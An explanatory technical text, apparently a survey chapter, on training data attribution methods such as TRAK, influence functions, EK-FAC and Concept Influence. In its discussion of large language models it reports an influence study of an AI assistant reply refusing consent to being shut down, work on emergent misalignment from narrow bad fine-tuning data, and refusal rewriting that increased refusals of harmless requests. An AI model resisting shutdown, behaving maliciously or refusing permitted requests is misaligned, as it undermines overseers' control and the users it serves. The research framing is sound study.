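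f̂(z, θ) = f(z, θ*) + ∇f(z, θ*) · (θ − θ*).

If we write g for the gradient ∇f(z, θ*) and collect the terms that don't contain θ, this becomes

f̂(z, θ) = θ · g + b, with b = f(z, θ*) − θ* · g.

This is the logistic regression formula with the gradient in place of the features. The approximation is linear only in the parameters. The gradient can depend on the input in a very complicated way, because it comes from the whole network.

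Suppose a network has two parameters, u and v, and its output on some input is u × v. Training ends at u = 2 and v = 3, where the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). The linear version is 3u + 2v − 6. At u = 2.1 and v = 3.1, it gives 6.5, close to the true output of 6.51. At u = v = 0, it gives −6 instead of 0. The approximation is therefore good for small changes to the trained parameters, but unreliable for a network whose training ended far from them.

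The linear model has a convex loss, unlike the network. The trained parameters θ* minimise this convex loss as long as training reached a point where the slope of the network's loss is zero. The two models have the same outputs and gradients at θ*, so the slope of the linear model's loss is zero there too, and a convex loss with zero slope is at its minimum. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that the two solutions coincide under their assumptions. TRAK can therefore take the gradients and the probabilities p from the trained network, without fitting a logistic regression or calculating the offsets.

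### The neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are, often by the dot product of their features. If the features are a network's gradients, we get the neural tangent kernel:

K(z, z′) = ∇f(z, θ) · ∇f(z′, θ).

This kernel measures how much training on one example changes the output on another. With very small training steps, the query's log-odds change at the rate

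(1 − p₁) K(z₁, q) + (1 − p₂) K(z₂, q) + … + (1 − pₙ) K(zₙ, q).

A training example has a large immediate effect on the query if the model isn't yet confident about that example and the example's gradient points in a similar direction to the query's.

Much of the theory of this kernel concerns extremely wide networks, in which it hardly changes during training. It does change in networks of ordinary width, and TRAK uses the kernel from the end of training, the "after kernel" in its name. Park and colleagues cite earlier findings that the linear approximation can be fairly accurate for networks with many parameters, and work suggesting that a network's features change quickly early in training and then stay roughly constant. TRAK models only this later stage, which the final kernel describes.

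### Choosing the output to linearise

The argument so far covers only two classes. One way to handle c classes is to split the task into c² two-class problems, but for ImageNet's 1,000 classes that would mean a million of them. Park and colleagues instead use a single output, the log-odds of the correct class against all the others together:

f(z, θ) = log[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the probability of the correct class. Rearranging this gives −log p = log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the two-class loss. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and two others 0.15 and 0.05. Then f = log 4, or about 1.39, and log(1 + e^(−1.39)) is about 0.22, the same as −log 0.8. The whole task has become one logistic regression in which every label is "correct". We have to know the query's correct class to calculate this output, which is not a problem for a labelled test set.

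The loss would be a worse choice to linearise because it curves sharply as a function of the log-odds, f. At f = 2, the loss is 0.13 and its slope is −0.12. If f fell to −2, a straight line with that slope would predict a loss of 0.60, but the actual loss would be 2.13. TRAK avoids this error by linearising only the step from parameters to log-odds, then using the exact formula to compute the loss from the log-odds.

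The same approach works for other models if the training loss is a convex function of the chosen output. The weight 1 − p then becomes minus the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Training CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, amounts to two classification tasks, picking the right caption for an image and picking the right image for a caption. Park and colleagues add the log-odds for the two tasks. For a language model trained to fill in masked words, they add the log-odds of the correct token at each masked position.

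### Random projection

The linear model still has as many features as the network has parameters. TRAK shortens each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix P:

φ(z) = Pᵀ ∇f(z, θ*).

Each of the k numbers is a random weighted sum of all the gradient's entries, with the same random weights used for every gradient. The product of the first numbers from two projected gradients equals the dot product of the original gradients on average, but it is very noisy. Averaging all k such products reduces the noise. For two gradients of length 1 at right angles, the typical error is 1/√k, or about 0.016 with k = 4,000. The error doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has.

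Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that a random projection to on the order of log(n)/ε² dimensions can preserve all the distances between n points to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Park and colleagues argue that the projected model trains in nearly the same way as the linear model, because the rate at which outputs change depends on gradients only through their dot products, which the projection approximately preserves.

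The saving in storage is very large. For 50,000 training examples and a hypothetical network with 10 million parameters, the full gradients would take up

50,000 × 10,000,000 × 4 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Projecting the gradients to 4,000 dimensions reduces their storage by a factor of 2,500, to 0.8 gigabytes. It also shrinks the matrix to invert from 10 million rows and columns to 4,000.

Storing the random matrix is also a problem, since for this network it would hold 40 billion numbers, or 160 gigabytes. Park and colleagues wrote software for graphics processors that generates the random numbers as needed instead of storing them. They report that it ran more than 200 times as fast as generating the matrix in blocks. Researchers still use projection. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes storing one projected gradient for each training example and reusing it for every query, with models of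 around 100 million parameters.

But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving distances isn't enough to preserve attribution scores, because the formula also inverts a matrix made from the gradients. Suppose two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query's gradient is (1, 0). If we ignore the weights for now and add up each training gradient's outer product with itself, the matrix is the identity, and the scores are 1 and 0. If we project each gradient to a single number by adding its two entries, all three gradients become 1. The matrix becomes 1² + 1² = 2, and both examples get a score of ½.

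Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, projection preserves the scores only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions among the training gradients, which is usually close to n when the network has more parameters than examples. With 50,000 examples, 4,000 dimensions would then be far too few.

With damping, what matters is the effective dimension,

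σ₁/(σ₁ + λ) + σ₂/(σ₂ + λ) + …,

where the σs are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix and λ is the damping constant. Eigenvalues much larger than λ count as nearly 1 and much smaller ones as nearly 0. For instance, a matrix with 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 990 of 0.001 has a rank of 1,000, but with λ = 0.1 its effective dimension is only about 19. The k needed for an error of ε is then on the order of the effective dimension divided by ε². Hu and colleagues recommend first choosing the damping that gives the best results on a validation set, then raising k to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension.

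TRAK has no damping term, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it directly. But preserving the undamped scores exactly may not be desirable. If the n training gradients are all independent and k is at least n, the undamped formula gives each training example a score of zero for every other training example. Projecting to fewer than n dimensions means the gradients can't all be independent, and Park and colleagues suggest that projection has an effect similar to regularisation.

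### Scores from a single model

TRAK now applies the Newton estimate to the projected gradients. Park and colleagues found that the matrix R and the leverage correction had little effect on the estimates, so they leave both out. If Φ is the matrix with one projected gradient in each row, the score of training example zᵢ is

τᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) × φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ).

Multiplying every projected gradient by the same constant doesn't change this score, because the inverse matrix cancels it.

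Suppose that three training examples have the projected gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that the query's is (1, 0). The model gives the correct classes of the training examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so their weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. (These numbers only illustrate the formula. In a model trained to its minimum, the weighted gradients would sum to zero.) The matrix ΦᵀΦ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying the query's gradient by this inverse gives (2/3, −1/3). We then take the dot product with each training gradient and multiply by the weight:

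| Training gradient | Plain dot product | With inverse matrix | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1/3 | 0.2 | −0.067 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

The plain dot product gives the first and third examples equal scores and the second a score of zero. The inverse matrix accounts for the model having to fit all three examples with the same parameters. Training on the second example increases the second parameter, which also raises the output on the third example. The first parameter decreases slightly to limit this rise. Since the query depends only on the first parameter, the second example lowers the query's output, even though their gradients are at right angles. The third example scores half as much as the first because part of its effect is on the second parameter.

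The weights reverse the order of the first and third examples. The model is already confident about the first, so that example has little effect on the final parameters, while the third still has a large effect. TracIn uses gradients of the loss, which include these weights, but it doesn't use an inverse matrix. With a single checkpoint, it would score the three examples in the proportions 0.1, 0 and 0.5, and would miss the second example's negative effect.

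*Under the Influence* describes the inverse of the curvature matrix in terms of whitening. If we multiply each gradient by the matrix's inverse square root, the influence score becomes an ordinary dot product of the rescaled gradients. This prevents a gradient direction shared by many training examples from dominating the scores.

TRAK's scores are on a different scale from the actual changes in log-odds. If we put R and the leverage correction back into the worked example, the three estimates become about 1.0, −2.2 and 5.6. Their order stays the same, but they are 15 to 33 times as large as TRAK's scores, depending on the training example.

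### The equivalence with influence functions

We can get almost the same formula from influence functions. The loss depends on the parameters through the log-odds f, so its gradient for example zᵢ is −(1 − pᵢ) gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-odds. Its Hessian has two parts:

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ − (1 − pᵢ) ∇²f(zᵢ, θ*).

The first part comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the log-odds, and the second from the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops the second part, which is the same as treating the network as linear in its parameters. Adding up the first part over all the training examples gives GᵀRG, where G is the matrix of unprojected gradients. If we use this matrix as the Hessian of the total loss, the influence of zᵢ on the query's log-odds is

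−∇f(q, θ*)ᵀ (GᵀRG)⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*) = (1 − pᵢ) g_qᵀ (GᵀRG)⁻¹ gᵢ.

This is the Newton estimate for the linear model without its leverage correction. Projecting the gradients and replacing R with the identity matrix gives TRAK's single-model score, a connection Park and colleagues note. If p(1 − p) is the same for every example, replacing R just rescales the scores. Otherwise, it is an approximation.

TRAK therefore differs from an influence function with Gauss-Newton curvature in using the log-odds as the output, applying a random projection, averaging over several models and thresholding small scores. The first two also had precedents. According to Park and colleagues, Wojnowicz and colleagues used random projections in 2016 to speed up influence estimates for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, and Achille and colleagues approximated influence with linearised networks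 in 2021.

Because of this equivalence, a single-model score has the same warm-start gap as other influence functions.

### Averaging over models

Park and colleagues want scores that reflect the training data rather than the random seed of one run, so they train M models, each on a random subset of the data and with its own random projection. The gradients of different models can't be averaged directly, because the same parameter may play different roles in two networks and the projections differ. But each model yields one number for each training example, and these numbers are comparable across models.

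Instead of averaging the finished scores, TRAK averages the weights 1 − pᵢ and the remaining part of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages:

τᵢ = [average of (1 − pᵢ)] × [average of φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ)].

If one model gives a weight of 0.1 and a remaining part of 0.6, and another gives 0.5 and 0.2, their scores are 0.06 and 0.10, which average 0.08. Multiplying the average weight by the average remaining part instead gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Park and colleagues say they chose the second calculation mainly for numerical stability.

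Training on subsets helps with redundant data. A model trained on two copies of a photograph will usually be confident about it, so both copies have small weights. A model trained on neither copy will be less confident, so the copies have larger weights, which raise the average. Park and colleagues also argue more generally that the Newton estimate approximates the effect of one example within one training set. Averaging it over random subsets therefore approximates the average effect that Feldman and Zhang estimated by training thousands of models. Datamodels are a regularised version of the same estimate. TRAK tries to estimate the same average effect with far fewer models by calculating each effect from gradients instead of measuring it.

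Strictly, a model's estimates should apply only to examples in its own subset, since one can't remove an example that the model never trained on. But Park and colleagues found slightly better results when each model contributed to the scores of all n examples.

Most of the compute goes to training the M models and calculating one gradient per example for each. One can then store the projected gradients, which take up 0.8 gigabytes per model in the earlier example. A new query requires only its own gradient from each model and some fairly small matrix multiplications. When training many models would take too much compute, one can train fewer and use several checkpoints from each run.

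### Removing small scores

Ilyas and colleagues had found that a network's output on a query often depends on only a few training examples. But TRAK's averaged formula gives nearly every example a nonzero score, and many of the small scores are probably noise. This noise adds up when we sum the scores of a large subset to predict its effect. If each of 25,000 scores has an independent error of 0.01, their sum has a typical error of about 1.6.

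TRAK's final step is soft-thresholding, a standard way to remove noise when most of the true values are thought to be zero. It moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount λ and sets any score that is already within λ of zero to exactly zero. With λ = 0.1, the scores 0.067, −0.067 and 0.167 become 0, 0 and 0.067. (This λ is unrelated to the damping constant.)

The general method sets λ to the value that gives the highest LDS on the models already trained, so it needs no extra training. In practice, Park and colleagues fixed the number of scores to keep for each query. For ImageNet, they kept 1,000 because each class has about 1,300 training images on average. They skipped this step for two tasks with only two classes, where it didn't help. They suggest that with more classes, each output depends on a smaller share of the training data.

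## Do influence estimates work on large language models?

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. That year, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* calculated influence in four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The researchers, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, had to reduce the compute needed to multiply a query's gradient by the inverse curvature matrix and to calculate gradients for millions of training passages.

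### Splitting the curvature matrix into factors

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs, a, by a matrix of weights to get a list of outputs. For one token (a word or part of a word), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

g aᵀ,

where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. Each weight's gradient is therefore one entry of g times one entry of a. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries.

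Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) reduces this with two assumptions. It ignores the curvature between different layers, so each layer gets its own matrix. Within a layer, it treats the inputs and the output gradients as statistically independent, so it can replace the average of a product with a product of averages. The layer's Gauss-Newton matrix then becomes

G ≈ A ⊗ S,

where A is the average of a aᵀ, S is the average of g gᵀ, and ⊗ (the Kronecker product) multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. In the example, A and S have only a million entries each. To multiply a gradient by the inverse of G, we arrange it as a matrix V of the same shape as the weights and calculate S⁻¹ V A⁻¹. The two small inverses serve every later query.

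The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and that a and g are both 1 for half of the tokens and both 3 for the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g² and gets 5 × 5 = 25. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions (its eigenvectors) but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly. With only one direction, this gives exactly 41. In a real layer the directions may be wrong too, so some error remains.

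The correction is useful for language models because a passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens. If the gradients of T tokens were independent, the curvature would be T times that of one token, and if they were identical it would be T² times. For a passage of 512 tokens, the two estimates differ by a factor of 512. The Anthropic team fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measured the corrected eigenvalues using the gradients of whole passages.

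For damping, they added a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. They acknowledged that this probably misses some patterns of influence.

### Searching millions of passages

Even if computing the inverse takes little compute, influence estimation still requires a gradient for each training passage. Computing these gradients for an entire pretraining dataset would take as much compute as pretraining the model, and a simple search would repeat the process for every query.

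One of the two shortcuts the Anthropic team tried was TF-IDF filtering, which scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The team then calculated influence only for the 10,000 highest-scoring passages. This saves a lot of time, but it can miss passages that influenced the model without sharing the query's wording.

The other shortcut was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries. Full query gradients would take too much memory, so the team stored compressed versions, each the product of two narrow matrices. With a width of 32, the error in the scores was negligible, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory. In most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages this way. This was a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some passages with higher scores.

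Batching requires all the queries in advance. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2025, compresses the gradients of the training passages instead, so that one can store them for later queries. TRAK also does this, but it projects the whole gradient. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe the cheaper alternative, which is to project a and g separately and then multiply the results:

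Σₜ (P_g gₜ)(P_a aₜ)ᵀ = P_g (Σₜ gₜ aₜᵀ) P_aᵀ.

The sum runs over the tokens of a passage, and P_a and P_g are small random matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has about 16.8 million entries. Projecting each side to 64 dimensions leaves 4,096 numbers, and the two projection matrices together have about half a million entries. A single random matrix that reduced the full gradient to 4,096 numbers would have 69 billion entries.

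Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar to trace a model's factual answers to its pretraining data. *Under the Influence* describes the method, which compresses the gradients and then approximates the curvature with the average outer product of each compressed gradient with itself, using both training passages and queries. It also scales every gradient to the same length, so that a few passages with very large gradients can't dominate the results. This scaling makes the score a cosine similarity, so it no longer estimates the size of a passage's effect.

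Software has since made these calculations feasible for larger models. Liu and colleagues ran simple gradient comparison, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors. Each run scored only 512 training passages, but the experiment shows that model size is no longer the main obstacle.

### Testing the calculation

The Anthropic team compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), because comparing them with retraining would have taken too much computation. In small image and regression networks and in the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC's correlation with the PBRF was about as high as LiSSA's, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries, because LiSSA has to start again for each one.

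This is good evidence that EK-FAC can adequately replace the slower calculation, but not that either method predicts how a model would turn out if it were pretrained without a given passage. The team expected their estimates to miss large reorganisations of a model during training, and they had no equivalent check for the 52-billion-parameter model.

More accurate curvature doesn't always give better attributions. *Under the Influence* cites Hong and colleagues, who reported in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) that K-FAC and EK-FAC have a lower approximation error than leaving out the curvature. It also cites fine-tuning experiments in which EK-FAC matched leave-one-out retraining more closely than TrackStar did, and others in which EK-FAC often did no better than plain gradient similarity. In its own experiments, correcting the eigenvalues gave no clear improvement over K-FAC.

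Liu and colleagues compared estimates with retraining in a very short training run. They further trained each of three pretrained models, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, on 512 passages for a single pass of 16 steps. For each of 50 randomly chosen training passages, they repeated the run without that passage and measured the change in loss on 64 held-out passages. On the smallest model, GPT-2, estimates from the AdamW formula had an average Spearman correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC's estimates.

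Influence estimates can therefore rank the effects of individual passages in a language model. But both methods follow the training run, and the test removed nearly every other source of variation. The changes were so small that Liu and colleagues had to turn off dropout (the random disabling of units during training) and use more precise arithmetic to measure them. Pretraining takes far more steps, so errors in such estimates can build up. Compressing the gradients also lowered accuracy. Keeping 8,192 gradient entries per layer gave higher correlations than keeping 512 on all three models, but took two to three times as long.

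### What the high-scoring passages look like

In the Anthropic team's best-known result, the high-scoring passages change with the size of the model. One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant says it doesn't consent to being shut down and wants to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news report saying an Israeli government without a majority had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. The next described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

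Other queries followed the same pattern. For an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips, a high-scoring passage for the smallest model was a legal text about the clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's top passages included worked mathematical problems. The difference was smaller on simple factual questions, because even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

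The team also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish and recalculated the influence of the ten English passages that had ranked highest for each original query. In the smallest model, these passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size, which suggests that larger models apply more of what they learn in one language to others.

Even in the largest models, a passage had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. By this pattern, a passage saying that George Washington was the first president would do little to help a model complete "The first president was", although a person could use the information in either direction.

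The scores can also be split by layer, because EK-FAC treats each layer separately. In the largest model, the middle layers gave high scores to passages with related themes, while the lowest and highest layers gave high scores to passages with shared words. Methods that use only the last layer to save time may therefore exaggerate the importance of wording.

These findings describe the estimates, which the team did not confirm by removing any of the passages. The team usually left out passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but didn't know whether such scores were errors. The replies also came from an assistant that was larger than any of the four models and had been fine-tuned, so the estimates concern how pretraining made such a reply possible rather than why the assistant gave it.

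### Finding the source of a fact

Text search is often better than influence estimates at finding the passages from which a model learned a fact, although one might expect good influence estimates to find them. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, at finding passages that state a fact. Earlier experiments on a smaller model, mT5, had a similar result. *Under the Influence* also cites work by Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

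This would be a clear failure if the aim were to find a citation, but influence is not the same as factual support. To tell whether a method has missed the real source, we need to know which data the model learned from.

*Under the Influence* constructs cases where the training examples responsible for a model's behavior are at least partly known. It removes every sentence with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction, from the training data, then trains one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model learns the construction, the removed sentences must have been necessary as a group, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

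The experiments used models with the architecture of GPT-2 and up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. The grammatical tests compared pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Filtering the two largest datasets lowered accuracy to chance or below for three of the four constructions.

Facts were much harder to isolate. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, as well as sentences that mentioned only one part if it was fairly rare. Even so, for a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The full model knew just 261 facts that the filtered model didn't.

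For cases that met this condition, the researchers calculated each training sentence's influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on an incorrect alternative. They ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences by this difference and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The table shows the best result among K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity for the model trained on the most data.

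| Property | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | up to 86% |
| Question word order; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method, so some form of curvature correction helped here. Sentences that mention both parts of a particular fact are rare, so even 26% is probably far better than choosing at random.

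BM25 found sentences with "himself" or "herself" perfectly, which is unsurprising because it searches for matching words. It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on everything else, including facts. The result for facts doesn't overturn the earlier ones, though, because it came from subtracting the BM25 score for an incorrect sentence from the score for a correct one. When the correct sentence says that Paris is in France and the incorrect one says Germany, this leaves little more than a search for "France". BM25 did substantially better with the ordinary ranking, which uses only the correct sentence.

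A matching incorrect sentence is rarely available outside such an experiment. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts and two of the constructions, but this ranking did not find the relevant sentences for reflexives or for words like "anymore".

Many of the other sentences in the top ten had part of the property. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, also requires a pronoun that matches "boy". Such sentences might help a model learn to use "himself", but the researchers judged this from the text and didn't test it by retraining. The filtered model had trained on similar sentences and still failed, so they weren't enough on their own.

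For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. Another group consisted of short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame these on scaling all gradients to the same length, which protects against one kind of misleading score but introduces another by giving a single name in a very short text a large weight.

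### Do different methods find the same examples?

When no one knows the true source, agreement between methods is a possible but uncertain sign that they are right. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks, using seven fine-tuned language models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and shared words.

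Three tests measured how well the methods agreed. The first compared how each method represents the similarities between training documents, and the second compared the complete rankings for each query. The third checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Two methods could do well on this last test and still rank the whole dataset noticeably differently.

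Methods that used the same kind of information represented documents similarly, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Agreement between methods that used different kinds of information was low and varied with the task, but was consistent across models. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can perform similarly in applications because they agree on the relative importance of individual documents, even if their full rankings differ.

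Low agreement means that at most one kind of method ranks all the effects of retraining accurately, but we can't tell from it which one does, if any. High agreement between two gradient methods is only weak evidence for either, since both start from the same gradients and can share the same errors.

### Removing data that causes bad behaviour

Developers often care less about a particular sentence than about a general tendency, such as giving harmful advice. An influence score for one harmful reply may reflect incidental details of its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by changing the output function. They first find a direction v in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and then use

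f(x, θ) = v · a(x, θ)

in the ordinary influence formula, where a(x, θ) is the activity of one layer on input x. A high score now means that a training example is estimated to strengthen the trait itself, rather than to make one reply more likely.

In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions picked out groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence picked out groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

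Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They used four datasets, containing misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths solutions. Half the examples in each were harmless. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores and fine-tuned again. Another language model rated how "evil" the resulting replies were, from 0 to 100.

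Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the rating substantially in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% could give a worse rating than training on everything. For insecure code, the full dataset gave a rating of about 1, while a selected subset gave a rating about ten times as high. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

Much simpler methods sometimes did nearly as well. If we ignore the curvature and the way parameters affect the layer's activity, Concept Influence reduces to comparing v with the training example's loss gradient. Kowal and colleagues show that this is closely related to measuring how much further the training reply lies in direction v than the model's own reply. The simplest version, called Vector Filter, skips the model's reply and takes the dot product of v with the activity on the training example.

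Vector Filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. Vector Filter worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths solutions. Those examples can contribute to bad behaviour without looking evil, and the gradient methods were more reliable on them.

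The benefit was less clear on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. This raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil rating of 0.8, the best result of any method. But the evil rating tended to rise with the amount of training data, so some of this improvement may have come from training on less data.

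### Deleting examples or rewriting them

Other attempts to change behaviour by deleting or reweighting examples have been less successful. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two: *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Zhe Li and colleagues, 2025) and a report on data filtering (Dohun Lee and colleagues, 2026). In both, examples chosen by influence often had little advantage over random ones. *Concept Influence* also cites Zhe Li and colleagues' finding that a large influence score can go with a negligible change in behaviour.

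Luo and colleagues asked whether the problem lay in the choice of examples or in what researchers did with them. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using 300 such questions as queries, they scored the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters with EK-FAC. They selected the top and bottom 2.5% of the ranked examples, then deleted them, counted them twice, or kept their instructions and replaced the responses. After each change, they retrained the model from the same starting point with the same data order.

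When Luo and colleagues deleted the examples or counted them twice, the effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes the reverse of those predicted, and other weights didn't help. However, replacing the examples' responses with refusals to answer consistently made the models abstain more often, and replacing the responses with attempts to answer made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

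They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are better. Without any change, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to selected examples | Highest influence | Lowest influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
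| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting the examples with the highest influence scores twice lowered the test score, and counting the lowest-scoring ones twice raised it. This is the opposite of what the influence scores predicted, though the differences are small enough that they could be noise. Rewriting examples to comply had a much larger effect, especially when those examples had the highest influence scores. But on another test of harmful requests, the choice of examples hardly mattered. The test score fell from 0.792 to 0.334 with the highest-scoring examples and to 0.346 with random ones. Rewriting examples to refuse also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

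Rewriting changes what an example teaches rather than its weight, so its success isn't evidence that the influence scores were accurate. The experiment does suggest that high and low scores both identify instructions relevant to the behaviour. Luo and colleagues found that examples from both ends of the ranking were unusually likely to involve unanswerable questions. When they instead selected examples by how strongly the model's internal activity represented unanswerability, rewriting them to abstain had much less effect, perhaps because many of them already declined to answer.

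### Why the results differ

Deleting examples changed behaviour in the experiments by Kowal and colleagues but not in those by Luo and colleagues. One likely reason is the amount of relevant data left. Half of the examples in the emergent misalignment datasets were deliberately bad, so removing a large, well-chosen group could change what most of the remaining data taught. Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5% of a more varied dataset, and the rest may have included many other examples that taught the same behaviour.

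The effect of an individual passage can be very small. In the Anthropic team's results, influence scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would raise the log-probability of a complete reply by 0.1, and removing the passage would make the reply about 10% less likely. Even if this estimate were exactly right, no one would notice the change in a reply of several sentences by reading the model's output. The leave-one-out test by Liu and colleagues could detect small effects because it measured the loss directly, while Luo and colleagues counted how often a model abstained.

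The tasks also differ in difficulty. To separate bad medical advice from good, a method only has to sort examples by type, and Vector Filter can often do this without estimating the effect of training. Predicting the effect of a single document is harder, and so far the good results come from short, controlled runs. The results for facts in *Under the Influence* fall in between, because the methods found relevant sentences far more often than chance but missed many of those known to matter as a group.

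The evidence is weakest for pretraining. The retraining tests on models with billions of parameters used fine-tuning or a few steps of further training. The controlled pretraining experiments used much smaller models and removed whole categories of sentences. When researchers attribute a large model's answer to a web page in its pretraining data, no one has yet directly tested whether the model would have answered differently without that page.

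## What can personalised image models show about influence?

*Under the Influence* tested attribution methods against a known answer by removing sentences from the training data of small language models. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) instead added pictures to the training of a large image generator.

They took Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image model, and briefly fine-tuned it on a chosen picture, the exemplar. This is called personalisation or customisation. They then used the tuned model to generate new pictures of whatever the exemplar showed. The exemplar influenced these pictures by construction, because the model was tuned on it, so a good attribution method should rank it above nearly all the pretraining images.

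Wang and colleagues tuned the model with Custom Diffusion, which takes about six minutes and 75 megabytes of storage per model. The method changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, and ties the exemplar to a made-up word, V\*. After training on one photograph captioned "V\* cat", the model can draw that cat when given the prompt "The V\* cat groomed itself meticulously" or a request for a watercolour of V\* cat.

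### The benchmark

The dataset contains two kinds of tuned model. Wang and colleagues trained 6,930 models, each on a single ImageNet photograph, to learn an object. They trained another 11,362 on sets of about seven pictures that share a style. These pictures came from artworks that users of the website Behance had grouped by style, and from Artchive, an online archive of well-known painters. The tuned models generated over 4 million images. ChatGPT wrote some of the prompts, and the others came from templates that put an object into different media or applied a style to different objects.

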